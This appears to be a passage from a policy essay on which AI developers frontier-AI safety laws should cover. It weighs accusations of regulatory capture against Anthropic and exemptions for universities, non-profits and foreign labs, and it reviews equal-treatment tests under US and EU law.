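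Sacks has also said that government testing before release would make developers queue at a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences), according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports him. A queue might slow everyone down, but it is a poor example of a barrier to small companies, because by the earlier estimate a month's delay costs A, B and D the same share of their revenue. The queue would favour large laboratories only if they could get to the front of it.

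Safety advocates, by contrast, suspect Anthropic of making the rules too weak. Thezvi argues that the draft protects Anthropic's business from government enforcement. Evaluators under the draft would not need a licence, so they could compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warns in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. If these critics are right, compliance would be cheap for both D and Anthropic, which would weaken Sacks's claim that the bill would keep rivals out.

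Commentators have argued at length about whether Anthropic is sincere. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* concedes that regulation often helps incumbents but takes Anthropic at its word. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reaches a similar view. But sincerity doesn't rule out capture, since a company can honestly believe in a rule that happens to suit it. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A company can lobby for good laws as well as bad ones, though, so its lobbying budget doesn't settle the question of capture either.

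Whom a proposal would bind is a more useful test. A 10^25 threshold would cover most of Anthropic's own 2026 models, which a 10^26 threshold would miss. This is strong evidence that Anthropic did not choose the lower figure only to burden others. Illinois's law, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, provides similar evidence. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law, while a network backed by a16z opposed it. However, large companies may also endorse a law because they expect compliance to cost them little.

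Companies can lobby for exemptions as easily as for barriers. Appenzeller and Perault cite a Texas proposal with a revenue threshold of $100 billion, which they think would still separate start-ups from larger companies. That threshold would exempt A, which earns $20 billion, and Anthropic, based on its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A revenue threshold would also exempt Safe Superintelligence, the real company most like C, and a16z was one of its early investors. The argument from a16z may still be right, but legislators should treat it with the same suspicion as Anthropic's.

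One safeguard is to require anyone who proposes a threshold to publish a list of the developers it would cover and those it would exempt, with an estimate of what each would pay. The FRONTIER Act could make lobbying for exemptions easier, because officials may raise its thresholds but not lower them. Companies just above a threshold would have a strong reason to ask for an increase, which officials could not later reverse.

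### Universities and non-profits

The usual reasons for an academic exemption like New York's are that universities have little money, share what they learn and don't sell products. None of these reasons makes it safer to keep a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP on a poorly secured server. Some universities are also far richer than B.

Few universities can afford to train such a model alone, so exempting them currently reduces safety only slightly. The exemption could become a loophole if a company paid a university to train a model and then used the results. It should therefore end when a commercial partner gets access to the weights or the university releases them, and it shouldn't cover security or incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't exempt universities, but cover only models in interstate or foreign commerce.

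Non-profit status is an even weaker reason for relief. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and donors can finance a dangerous model just as investors can. Revenue tests may also treat donations and investment differently, while a test based on research spending would treat them alike. American accounting rules generally count donations to a charity as revenue, but not money that investors pay for shares. A charity that received $600 million a year in donations could therefore count as a large frontier developer under the state laws, while C, with $2 billion a year from investors, would not.

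### Foreign developers

Equal protection gives no reason to treat a model differently because its developer is abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market, and the FRONTIER Act would apply to any that operate in American interstate or foreign commerce.

Enforcing the same rule on foreign developers is harder. Suppose a foreign laboratory with no American office publishes a model's weights online. American companies can download the model and sell access to it, but the regulator may have no way to collect a fine from the laboratory. B then pays $10.6 million for compliance while its foreign rival pays nothing. Exempting B would make competition fairer but leave the public exposed to two unchecked models instead of one. A better remedy would be to require large companies that host the foreign model in the United States to obtain test results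 before offering it.

Equal duties can also cost foreign developers more. The AI Act adds a fixed cost for most developers of general-purpose models based outside the EU by requiring them to appoint a representative there. A revenue test could class state-funded foreign laboratories as small despite their resources, because they may report little revenue.

World Trade Organization rules require a country to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own in services where it has promised equal access. A compute threshold is neutral in its wording, but a government would risk a complaint if it set the threshold just above its own companies' models and below those of their foreign rivals.

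### What the law requires

Under the US Constitution, courts ordinarily uphold a law that treats businesses differently if the legislature could have had any rational reason for the distinction. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court said that a legislature may address a problem one step at a time. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court added that the legislature needs no evidence to support its reason. The $500 million revenue threshold should pass this test easily, because a legislature could reasonably think that larger companies can better afford compliance.

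The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to consider less burdensome alternatives when they propose a rule with a significant effect on many small businesses, non-profits or local governments. They don't have to adopt the alternatives. The law could apply to regulations under the FRONTIER Act, but few frontier developers are small enough to count as small.

EU law sets a stricter test. Legislators must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have an objective justification. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's carbon market included steel but left out chemicals and aluminium. The Court of Justice accepted that the sectors were comparable but upheld the difference in treatment. The chemical industry had so many sites that including it at the start would have made the market hard to run, and aluminium's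 emissions were much lower than steel's. An AI law that begins with the largest developers could rely on similar reasons.

EU measures must also be proportionate, meaning they must suit their aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden for what they achieve. D would have a good argument against a $5 million audit if a $1 million test protected the public equally well, but a much weaker one if its only complaint were that A could more easily afford the audit.
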